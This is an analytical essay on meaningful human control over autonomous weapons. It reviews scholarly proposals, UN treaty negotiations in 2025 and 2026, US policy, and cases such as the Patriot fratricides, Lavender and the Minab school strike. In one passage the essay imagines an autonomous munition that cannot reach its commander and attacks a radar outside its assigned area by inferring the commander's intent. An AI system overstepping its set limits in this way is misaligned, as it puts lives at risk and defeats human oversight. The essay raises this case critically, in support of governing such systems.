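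Wood argues that people control many things without watching over them. A soldier who lays an anti-tank mine or fires long-range artillery cannot take the decision back, yet we don't usually say the soldier has no control over the weapon. A longer gap between the decision and its effect calls for more precautions, but in Wood's view the gap alone never removes control.

Some of these precautions for the munition are physical. A small warhead cannot destroy a large building, and a timer can end the search. The commander also chooses the place and the hour. People set the targeting parameters, such as which signals count, how close a match must be, how many sensors must agree and which markings rule out an attack. Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can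 keep it away from building sites, use it at night when bulldozers are not in use, or add a camera.

Wood adopts Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules for a weapon, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. In Wood's view, meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop. A weapon used this way extends the commander's will, whereas analysts who defer to whatever targets a computer recommends have offloaded their will to the computer, even if they approve every strike. Wood assumes that commanders act in good faith and understand the weapon's limitations, and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

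By these standards, the commander may launch the munition if the radars are likely to stay in the fields and the stored list does not match the radars of civilian airports. If radars often pass through villages, the commander should shorten the search or use something else.

It is less clear whether a reckless launch would show a lack of control. Wood holds that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful control over it and is using it criminally, but also that control requires enough competence to foresee what a weapon will do. If Wood is right about the gun, a commander who knew about the school and did not care would also have meaningful control. Other laws would then have to forbid the launch, as with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon.

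The schoolyard is a harder case, because the limits were sensible when the commander set them. Wood replies that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, and that people control what they set in motion but never the whole outcome. That is true, but a bullet usually lands within seconds, whereas this commander chose a two-hour search. In the calculation above, shortening the search to ten minutes would reduce the risk from 11% to 1%. Wood's argument is therefore convincing for short searches in places where little changes, but less so for longer searches or busier places. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) takes the firmer position that states should prohibit all weapons with people out of the loop, but may accept some that a person supervises, under restrictive conditions.

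### A strict default with agreed exceptions

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini think the amount of human control a weapon needs depends on what it is for, where it operates and how it works, so looking for one rule for every weapon is a mistake. They start from three purposes of human control: people should stop a malfunctioning weapon from harming civilians, somebody should be criminally responsible if an attack by the weapon breaks the law, and moral agents rather than machines should make decisions about people's lives.

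They express this in if-then rules. One of their examples is roughly as follows: if a weapon's only function is to defend against objects, and it operates in a sufficiently structured setting, then a person must supervise its selection of targets and be able to override it. A ship's anti-missile gun could satisfy this rule, but the radar-hunting munition could not:

| | Ship's anti-missile gun | Radar-hunting munition |
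|---|---|---|
| What it is for | Defence against missiles | Attack on radars, which may have crews |
| Where it operates | Open sea | Land where civilians may appear |
| How it works | Fires at incoming missiles within seconds | Searches for up to two hours |
| What a person must do | Supervise and be able to override | Choose the target |

The munition's last entry comes from the default rule. Unless states have agreed on an exception, a person must choose the target, as at the first two of Sharkey's levels. This rule is far more specific than the principle that states endorsed in 2019, which requires only that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. Under the default, the army may launch the munition at a particular radar that somebody has chosen, but may not send it to find one. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not exempt even a Brimstone missile that searches an area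 marked on a map, although it cannot loiter and they consider it a borderline case.

They do allow full autonomy in one narrow case, when the limits on space and time are so tight that targeting decisions can be reliably traced to people. Wood could fairly reply that this concedes the main point, that prior limits can sometimes be enough. The two sides still disagree about how tight the limits must be and who decides. Wood leaves much of this to the commander, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree on it in advance.

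The main difficulty is that states may take decades to agree, and they could argue about "sufficiently structured" for as long as they have argued about "meaningful". Amoroso and Tamburrini defend the strict default as a precaution. If it turns out to be too strict, states can negotiate another exception, but they cannot reverse the deaths a badly controlled weapon has caused. This is a good reason to be strict about weapons that search for targets, but a weaker one for a missile shield, because people may also die while states negotiate an exception for it.

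### Command in place of control

Some writers prefer to ask whether people command a weapon rather than whether they control it. Devitt points out that people cannot think as fast as a cyber defence system or stay alert through a long, uneventful undersea patrol, and proposes that they do their thinking beforehand. Devitt models this on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

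A commander would prepare an "advance control directive" with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing fast systems and speeding up slow ones until people could follow the decisions. The directive would then describe the weapon and the conditions in which it works, the missions it may carry out, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records the weapon must keep. Devitt argues that commanders cannot take moral responsibility for a mission if their staff give them only some of the facts, just as patients cannot give valid consent if their doctors mislead them.

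Devitt claims only that an army needs a directive for its use of an autonomous weapon to be justified, not that a directive makes any particular attack acceptable. In the radar case, a rehearsal might well lead somebody to ask what happens if a radar appears next to a building. The planners could then load a map of schools and forbid attacks near them, or cancel the mission. Wood's approach also allows such a map, but a rehearsal makes somebody more likely to think of it.

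Devitt reports a wealth of evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent, fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and it is very hard to discuss every possibility beforehand. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not revise what they agreed. The restriction helps, but never revising the instructions may make things worse, because a munition will then carry them out even if circumstances have changed and they are outdated.

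Another paper called *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes its model from mission command, which began in the Prussian army. A commander explains the purpose of a mission, the result to achieve and the risks to accept, and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. They object that such oversight needs a communication link, which an enemy can attack, and gives up much of the machine's speed. They would instead treat the machine as a subordinate that acts within the commander's intent, and place accountability at the level of the military unit.

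They illustrate this with an invented story about an unmanned vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report any deviation that would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through at first, so it takes the detour without waiting for a reply. The commander approves when the message arrives. Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, because the vehicle served the purpose of the mission when it could not ask for permission.

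The same behaviour would be alarming in a weapon. A more capable munition might have orders to clear a path for aircraft by dawn, but find no radar inside its area, detect one 300 metres outside, and be unable to reach the commander. If it followed the same logic as the vehicle, it might attack. The commander could have told the vehicle to turn round, but could not undo the deaths caused by an explosion.

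Hepworth and colleagues could reply that they also require certified bounds and legal and ethical guardrails. A commander could make the edge of the area an absolute limit and leave the choice of route flexible. This seems sensible, but the absolute limits would then keep the attack under control, much as Wood proposes, and the commander's intent would guide only the remaining choices. Mission command also depends on mutual trust, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that this does not apply to machines. The simple munition in the original case cannot interpret anyone's intent, so calling its launch "command" adds little beyond the limits on its area, time and targets.

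### Certification

M. L. Cummings, a former navy fighter pilot whose Tomahawk experiment Sharkey cited, would replace the requirement for meaningful human control with one for "meaningful human certification." Her article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019) describes meaningful human control as illusory, since operators who must make life-and-death decisions under time pressure, with more information than they can absorb, do not have it. Weapons that can reliably hit fixed, mapped targets chosen in advance are already beyond real-time human control, and Cummings thinks they make fewer mistakes than the people they replaced.

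Cummings therefore wants people and machines to divide work so that together they make fewer mistakes than people make alone. Under this approach, the army could use a certified munition against a fixed radar at known coordinates. The army could not use it to search for mobile radars until testers had shown that the munition could do so safely, and in 2019 Cummings thought the technology was not ready for changing environments.

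Certification depends on the quality of the tests. The munition might identify every military radar correctly in trials and still hit the one in the schoolyard, because it detects radars, not schools. Testers might not think to include schools in the trials, and somebody would still have to judge whether this valley today resembles the test range. Cummings can reply that an operator with a few seconds and a poor picture might miss the school too, and that a person in danger has good reason to prefer whichever method makes fewer mistakes. This is a strong reason to require certification, but certification cannot replace the commander's judgement about a particular launch.

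### Whether people can still exercise the judgement

All these proposals assume that someone can make a sound moral judgement at the right moment. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, doubts that people who work through such systems can. Like Huelss, she holds that the sensors, software and screens help shape what the user notices and which actions seem reasonable. She argues mainly against the idea that a weapon is just a tool that does nothing until its user decides.

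Schwarz draws on Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control and describes three obstacles to it. The first is uncritical trust in computers, which Sharkey also warns about. The second is that operators often cannot tell what a computer's suggestion is based on, and frequent software updates make it hard to learn how the system behaves. The third is that the system works faster than operators can think, and its predictions create a sense of urgency. An operator who receives a dubious order from a human commander may know that commander's training and prejudices well enough to challenge it, but usually has no such knowledge of a program.

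Trabucco gives an example of how a screen can influence a decision. An operator who reads that a target is 95% likely to be hostile may respond differently from one who reads that there is a 5% chance it is not, although the two statements give the same information.

Schwarz fears that people will lose the ability to make moral decisions about killing because they rarely have to make one unaided. She writes mostly about operators, but her argument also counts against the other proposals. Planners who set limits may accept an area and a target list that software has suggested. Commanders who rehearse a directive see only the civilians whom somebody put into the simulation, and certifiers may get used to treating deaths as an error rate.

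This last claim goes beyond her evidence. The studies she cites show that people rely too much on computers during a task, not that their moral abilities decline over the years. Her argument might also count against conventional military planning, since officers have long planned attacks with maps and staff reports that leave out most of what matters to the people living there. And the obstacles do not affect every proposal equally. Planners with a week to prepare are not under the time pressure Schwarz describes, and they can understand a munition that matches radar signals against a list much better than a program that learned to recognise targets from millions of images.

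Schwarz would keep meaningful human control as a legal idea, which she thinks can secure a minimum of human involvement and help people resist the claim that full autonomy is inevitable. But her argument gives an army a reason to check whether its people are still exercising judgement, wherever in the process it has placed them. If planners have approved a hundred launches without changing an area, shortening a search or refusing a mission, the army should find out whether all the plans were good or the planners had stopped reading them.

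## Human control in treaty drafts and national policy on weapons

An army can check whether its planners still read what they approve, but other countries usually cannot. Governments have therefore tried to write human control into international law, mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols for different weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) met for a total of 30 days under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. The parties had asked it to formulate the elements of an "instrument", also by consensus, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

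### The draft of December 2025

The group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair kept revising during the talks. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a weapon, or several, combined with technological components, which together can identify targets, select them and engage them without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

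This is close to the standard definition, and the reference to technological components excludes soldiers. A weapon still counts if it only damages objects, or if a person has set the parameters of its targets. The point about parameters matters because it rules out the argument that people have already chosen the targets by writing a target list. The Pentagon made roughly that argument when it called its anti-ship missile semiautonomous.

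The word "identify" may narrow the rolling text, as Human Rights Watch warned. Suppose an analyst marks ten objects on a screen as enemy tanks and leaves a drone to pick one and attack it. The ICRC's definition covers the drone because it selects and engages a target, but on a strict reading the rolling text excludes it because the analyst identified the tanks.

On human control, the text holds that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that people use these weapons in compliance with international law. It lists measures that states should take, in substance these:

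- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics.
- The people responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, even by learning in the field.
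- People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The radar-hunting munition, which nobody can contact during its two-hour search, could satisfy the draft's list. Its commander chose the area and the time, its stored set of target radars does not change, and a timer ends the search. Because the text says "and/or", the timer is enough; "and" alone would also require a radio link. Under the draft, as in Wood's account, limits set before launch can be a form of control, and no human decision is required close to each attack. Lawyers could still argue about whether the commander had "adequately" anticipated a radar in a schoolyard.

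The measures on human control are also weakly worded. The text says only that states "should" take them, whereas it prohibits some uses outright, such as using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Human Rights Watch objected that the prohibitions mostly repeat existing law and that none of them covers weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control.

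A less obvious weakness is that the text treats control as a means of complying with the law. A government that could show its weapon followed the laws of war on its own might argue that the context called for very little control. The wording does not support the view that a machine should never decide who dies, however accurate it is.

### What the group cut in September 2026

The chair circulated a draft final report in July 2026. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed it as a sufficient basis for negotiations, partly because it required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch had complained that the December text dropped a similar line. The July draft restored this language, but it was removed on the last day of talks.

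That day was Friday 4 September. An automatic United Nations transcript records the chair proposing that evening to "stop the clock", which lets diplomats continue past a deadline. The group adopted its report in the early hours of Saturday. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying a Washington Post investigation, describes nearly 15 hours of revisions by American and Russian diplomats. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations. The UN had switched off its cameras, and civil society observers had to leave.

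The final version dropped predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, along with the references to ethical considerations and to design and development (Human Rights Watch, 2026). It also refers only to international humanitarian law (the laws of war), whereas the draft referred to international law in general.

Predictability is probably the most serious loss for human control. A commander who controls a weapon only through limits set beforehand needs to know how it will behave within them. A two-hour limit is little help if the munition sometimes mistakes a weather radar for a missile radar. The loss is partial, however. In den Bosch said when he presented the report a week later that it still requires people to be able to understand the weapons' anticipated effects in different circumstances, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting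 Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting. An army could hardly meet that requirement with an unpredictable weapon, but the words "predictable" and "reliable" would have given testers something more definite to measure.

Traceability and explainability matter more after an attack, when they help investigators find out how a system reached a targeting decision and who was responsible for it. (Traceability here refers to records, unlike Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which is about people.) If the munition hits an ambulance and keeps no record of the signal it matched, investigators may be unable to tell whether the planners loaded a bad list or the sensor failed.

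By dropping design and development, the report makes engineers answerable for less, although Umbrello's account of human control depends on them as much as on planners. Engineers still have some responsibility, since the report refers to legal reviews of new weapons. The report also covers only the laws of war, which leaves out police and border guards, who mostly work under human rights law. The ICRC had warned that weapons built to find people on a battlefield could end up in police work.

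The Post also reported the removal of a provision that would have required humans to review targets identified by artificial intelligence before an attack. Human Rights Watch's list does not include this deletion. The closest provision in the December text required a human to assess the legal obligations, which a commander might do once for a whole mission, so it is hard to tell how much review the deleted provision would have added.

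### What the chair and Türkiye put on record

Before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch read out how delegations had understood its characterisation of the weapons. The characterisation depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, not on its primary function or intended purpose. The group had considered and rejected proposals to take those into account. An army therefore cannot exclude a weapon from the characterisation by calling it a surveillance drone.

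He also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out, such as a particular enemy formation. If people specify only a class, and the system selects which objects in the class to attack, the characterisation covers the system. This partly settles the case of the tanks in the valley. A drone ordered to hit any tank it finds there counts as autonomous, while a drone aimed at one column that an officer has chosen apparently does not.

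However, the column may change after the officer has chosen it. If a civilian lorry joins, someone or something has to decide whether the lorry belongs to the group. If the drone decides, it is making the kind of selection the characterisation is meant to cover.

Türkiye joined the consensus but recorded several reservations. In its view, the references to "control and human judgment" set no legal standard beyond the existing laws of war and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood each "must" in the text as a reminder of obligations states already have.

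Türkiye is right that nothing in the text requires constant control, since the December draft allowed a weapon that nobody can contact. Its claim about legal standards is also plausible for a non-binding report. But if every state took this view, the paragraph on human control would add almost nothing, because the laws of war do not mention human control of machines. Roff and Moyes have to infer such a duty from Additional Protocol I, to which Türkiye is not a party.

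Word order may matter too. Human Rights Watch asked delegates to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control" in a statement delivered on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The Turkish delegation and In den Bosch both spoke afterwards of "control and human judgment", in which only the judgement clearly has to be human. Under that wording, a government could count one program supervising another as control, as long as a person had exercised judgement earlier.

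### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November and had to decide what the group should do next. Support for a treaty had grown quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW, which therefore had a say. During the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98, according to the legal news service Jurist, but that figure includes states that were only open to the idea.

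The governments' positions come from the September transcripts, from Jurist and from Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian:

| Government | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany and Italy | Negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year |
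| United States | Voluntary norms, with each state imposing its own controls |
| Russia | Keep discussing; existing law is enough, and states should choose their own forms of control |
| Israel | No timetable for a binding instrument |
| Türkiye | No step towards a binding instrument |
| United Kingdom | Did not join the Irish-led call; wanted a mandate with broad support |
| China | A mandate acceptable to everyone |

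Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed over the last two days. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press reports the same outcome. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement, and added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

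At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The group of experts now has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and states will decide only at the end whether it should be binding.

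Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The optimistic view has some merit, because elaborating an instrument goes further than formulating elements of one. But the omission of "prohibitions and restrictions" matters more than the change of verb, because a list of good practices would now fulfil the mandate. Any party can still veto something stronger.

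Voluntary norms, which the United States prefers, have not been gaining support either. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the document produced at the 2024 international summit on military AI in Seoul, but only 35 of 85 participants signed its successor.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW, as they did with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. A smaller group of states could agree on a much stricter definition of human control because it would not need Russian or American consent. The treaty would not bind either country unless it joined.

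### American policy

The United States has had its own rule, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023, and an official described the revision as "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). According to the Congressional Research Service, as quoted by First Amendment Watch, the directive requires designs that let both commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about using force.

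The Pentagon's requirement that weapons allow "appropriate" levels of human judgement over the use of force applies mainly to designers, because a weapon can allow judgement that nobody exercises. It does not require judgement over each target. A commander who thinks carefully before launching a radar-hunting munition has exercised judgement over the use of force, even though the munition picks the radar. The Pentagon decides whether that level of judgement is appropriate. Some flexibility is sensible, because a ship's anti-missile gun and a drone over a city call for different amounts of human attention, but outsiders cannot use the word "appropriate" to show that the Pentagon has got the amount wrong.

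The directive's procedures are more specific than its best-known phrase. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) describes them as ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits and allow for termination. He wrote because a new revision was coming, and he feared that a hurried update might cut back testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS.

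The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, and defines controllability as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it as needed. This is stricter in one respect than the directive's phrase. If the munition used AI to recognise radars, nobody could monitor or correct it during its two-hour search. But the memorandum does not specify when the correction must happen, so the Pentagon might argue that it is enough to study the results and change the software before the next launch.

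The memorandum also aims to stop companies from being able to disable or secretly alter AI that soldiers depend on. In a dispute over who should set limits on military AI, Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one, although a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August. Both treaties and companies that refuse to let their models operate autonomous weapons need a definition of the term, and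 Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, regards the lack of an agreed one as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

### The Red Cross position

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, a ban on using autonomous weapons against people, and limits on all others. It relies less on the word "control" than the UN group does and more on rules about targets, which are easier for an outsider to check.

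The ICRC's August 2026 paper proposed two additions to the UN text. One would ban autonomous weapons that people design or use so that somebody's presence, approach or touch sets them off, or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, wounded soldiers or soldiers who are surrendering. The other addition would limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is much less likely to change use than a bus, which may be a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning but could be taking children to school by the time a weapon finds it.

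These rules would exclude some weapons that the December draft might allow, such as a drone that searches for people carrying rifles. They would not exclude the radar-hunting munition, because a military radar is military by nature even in a schoolyard, and the munition responds to the radar's signal, not to the crew beside it. Autonomous weapons could therefore still kill people under the proposed ban, which depends on what triggers the weapon. Protecting the school would also require limits on where and for how long the munition may search, which is why the ICRC wanted the UN group to keep its detailed measures on human control in addition to the ban.

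### Control, judgement and involvement

The vaguest wording so far came from a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, as Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

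Taken literally, the various formulas ask for quite different things:

| Wording | The machine must | The operator must | The organisation must |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" (UN draft, December 2025) | Keep to its parameters, and let people switch it off or switch itself off | Know the weapon's capabilities and limits | Assess the law and limit targets, time, area and number of engagements |
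| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (United States) | Allow people to exercise judgement | Exercise as much as the Pentagon considers appropriate | Decide how much is appropriate |
| Rules on targets (ICRC) | Not respond to people as targets | Use it only against objects that are military by nature | Refuse to develop weapons triggered by people |
| Humans "involved" (Bessent's account) | Nothing in particular | Take some part in the decision | Keep a person somewhere in the process |

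Judgement and control do not always go together. A legal adviser who concludes that a strike would be unlawful, but has no way to reach the drone, has exercised judgement without control. If an operator can stop the drone at any moment but sees only a dot on a map, they have some control but very little information on which to base a judgement. The December draft was right to call for both, though it allowed different people to supply them at different times. The American phrase mentions only judgement, so the directive has to secure control through its other procedures, which is one reason the coming revision matters.

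An officer who switches on a targeting network in the morning counts as "involved" in every attack it makes that day. China's term, "human control", sounds much stronger, but its 2018 definition of an autonomous weapon excluded any weapon that people can switch off. If China still means the same thing, an off switch would be enough for human control, and both governments could comply with the agreement as they each describe it even if the officer never looks at a target.

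## How much control people have over weapons now in use

Being able to stop a weapon gives people control of it only if they can tell when to stop it, which can be hard. Air-defence crews, for example, have supervised largely automatic weapons for decades, usually with the power to stop an attack, and some have shot down airliners and friendly aircraft.

### Air defence

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines 28 air-defence systems, from ships' guns to ballistic-missile interceptors, that at least 60 states have operated. It records which tasks each machine performs, how quickly it reacts, how many targets it can track at once and how upgrades have changed it. It also studies four systems involved in disasters. Three shot down airliners: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020. The fourth, the American Patriot,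 shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

They found that as machines took over more of the work, operators went from controlling the weapon to watching it, and were left with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Some systems formally require a person to approve each attack, but at machine speed that approval can become a veto with a time limit. The weapon then moves from Sharkey's third level to the fourth, even though the rules haven't changed.

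Bode and Watts conclude that, besides being able to abort an attack, operators must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's decisions. They treat control at the moment of use as more decisive than control during design. Wood, by contrast, thinks limits set beforehand can be enough.

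The study shows how crews lose control but not how often, since some of the systems it covers were chosen because they had failed. It also relied on public material, including manufacturers' marketing. Automation was not always at fault. The US Navy's investigation of Iran Air 655 found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending.

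### The Patriot shootings

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot (FlightGlobal). The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the system had misidentified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile.

According to the British board of inquiry, the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But they believed a missile was coming towards them, and waiting would have seemed reckless.

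They also had little to go on except the machine's conclusions. According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot control station displays these as icons on a screen, so an operator sees that the computer has identified a missile but not how good the evidence is. The obvious cross-check was a coded radio signal that prompts an aircraft to identify itself as a friend, but the Defense Science Board found that this system had performed very poorly, as it already had in many training exercises. A crew couldn't easily ask anyone else either, because links to other radars and headquarters were weak and a battery could be "very much alone".

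Training made this worse. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft. The Defense Science Board said that the Army had taught operators to trust the software and that the operating procedure was largely automatic.

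That procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. An operator could know that the software was almost always right about aircraft and still have good reason to doubt a particular alarm. Crews who had trained to face many missiles were unlikely to have that doubt.

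After the shootings, commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, and recognised that this would take new software, displays and training. It also judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. A rule that made crews deliberate at length over every target might have saved three airmen, but it might also have let a missile through.

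### Software that recommends targets in Gaza

A system that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon under the broad definition, because it cannot attack anything. A person has to approve each target and may have more time to decide than a Patriot crew. But commanders can use up the extra time by asking for more targets.

The journalist Yuval Abraham gave the most detailed account of such a system in Gaza, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine in 2024. They described a program called Lavender that rated how likely people were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war, it marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, according to the officers. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases.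 If that rate held for the whole list, up to 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

The Israeli army denies using artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict who is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and says that its analysts must examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders have not been able to inspect the system or its records. Both sides agree that people were involved between the program's output and the bombing. They disagree about whether those people did any real checking, and showing that a human was in the loop can't settle that.

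### The Minab school

The American and Israeli campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven included Anthropic's Claude model, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to earlier reports cited by The Decoder. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, although analysts had presumably prepared many of the targets beforehand.

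One of the strikes that day hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The research group Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children (Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces were responsible, and called the attack indiscriminate and a war crime. It concluded that US forces had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly (Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, 2026).

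The Pentagon has not published its own investigation. Its officials stress that Maven does not select targets on its own and that human commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarizes Bloomberg's coverage. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that retired general David Petraeus also believes a person made the final decision about Minab.

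Accounts of what went wrong before that decision conflict:

- **Why the school was a target.** Bloomberg reported that military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander there. Both could be true.
- **What Maven did.** Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people instead, and the article points out that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites it already knows.
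- **Whether there was a warning.** CNN's sources said that the targeting platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). But Bloomberg reported that some staff had expected Maven to flag the outdated information and that it did not, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter.

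The last disagreement matters most for human control. If officials dismissed warnings, they could have prevented the strike but chose to act quickly, whereas if there was no warning, they were relying on a check that did not exist.

Either way, an analyst had noticed the change years earlier. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, satellite images from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings, and in 2019 the analyst recorded the changes in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon had also ended its programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025. That programme called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The regional command's team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site.

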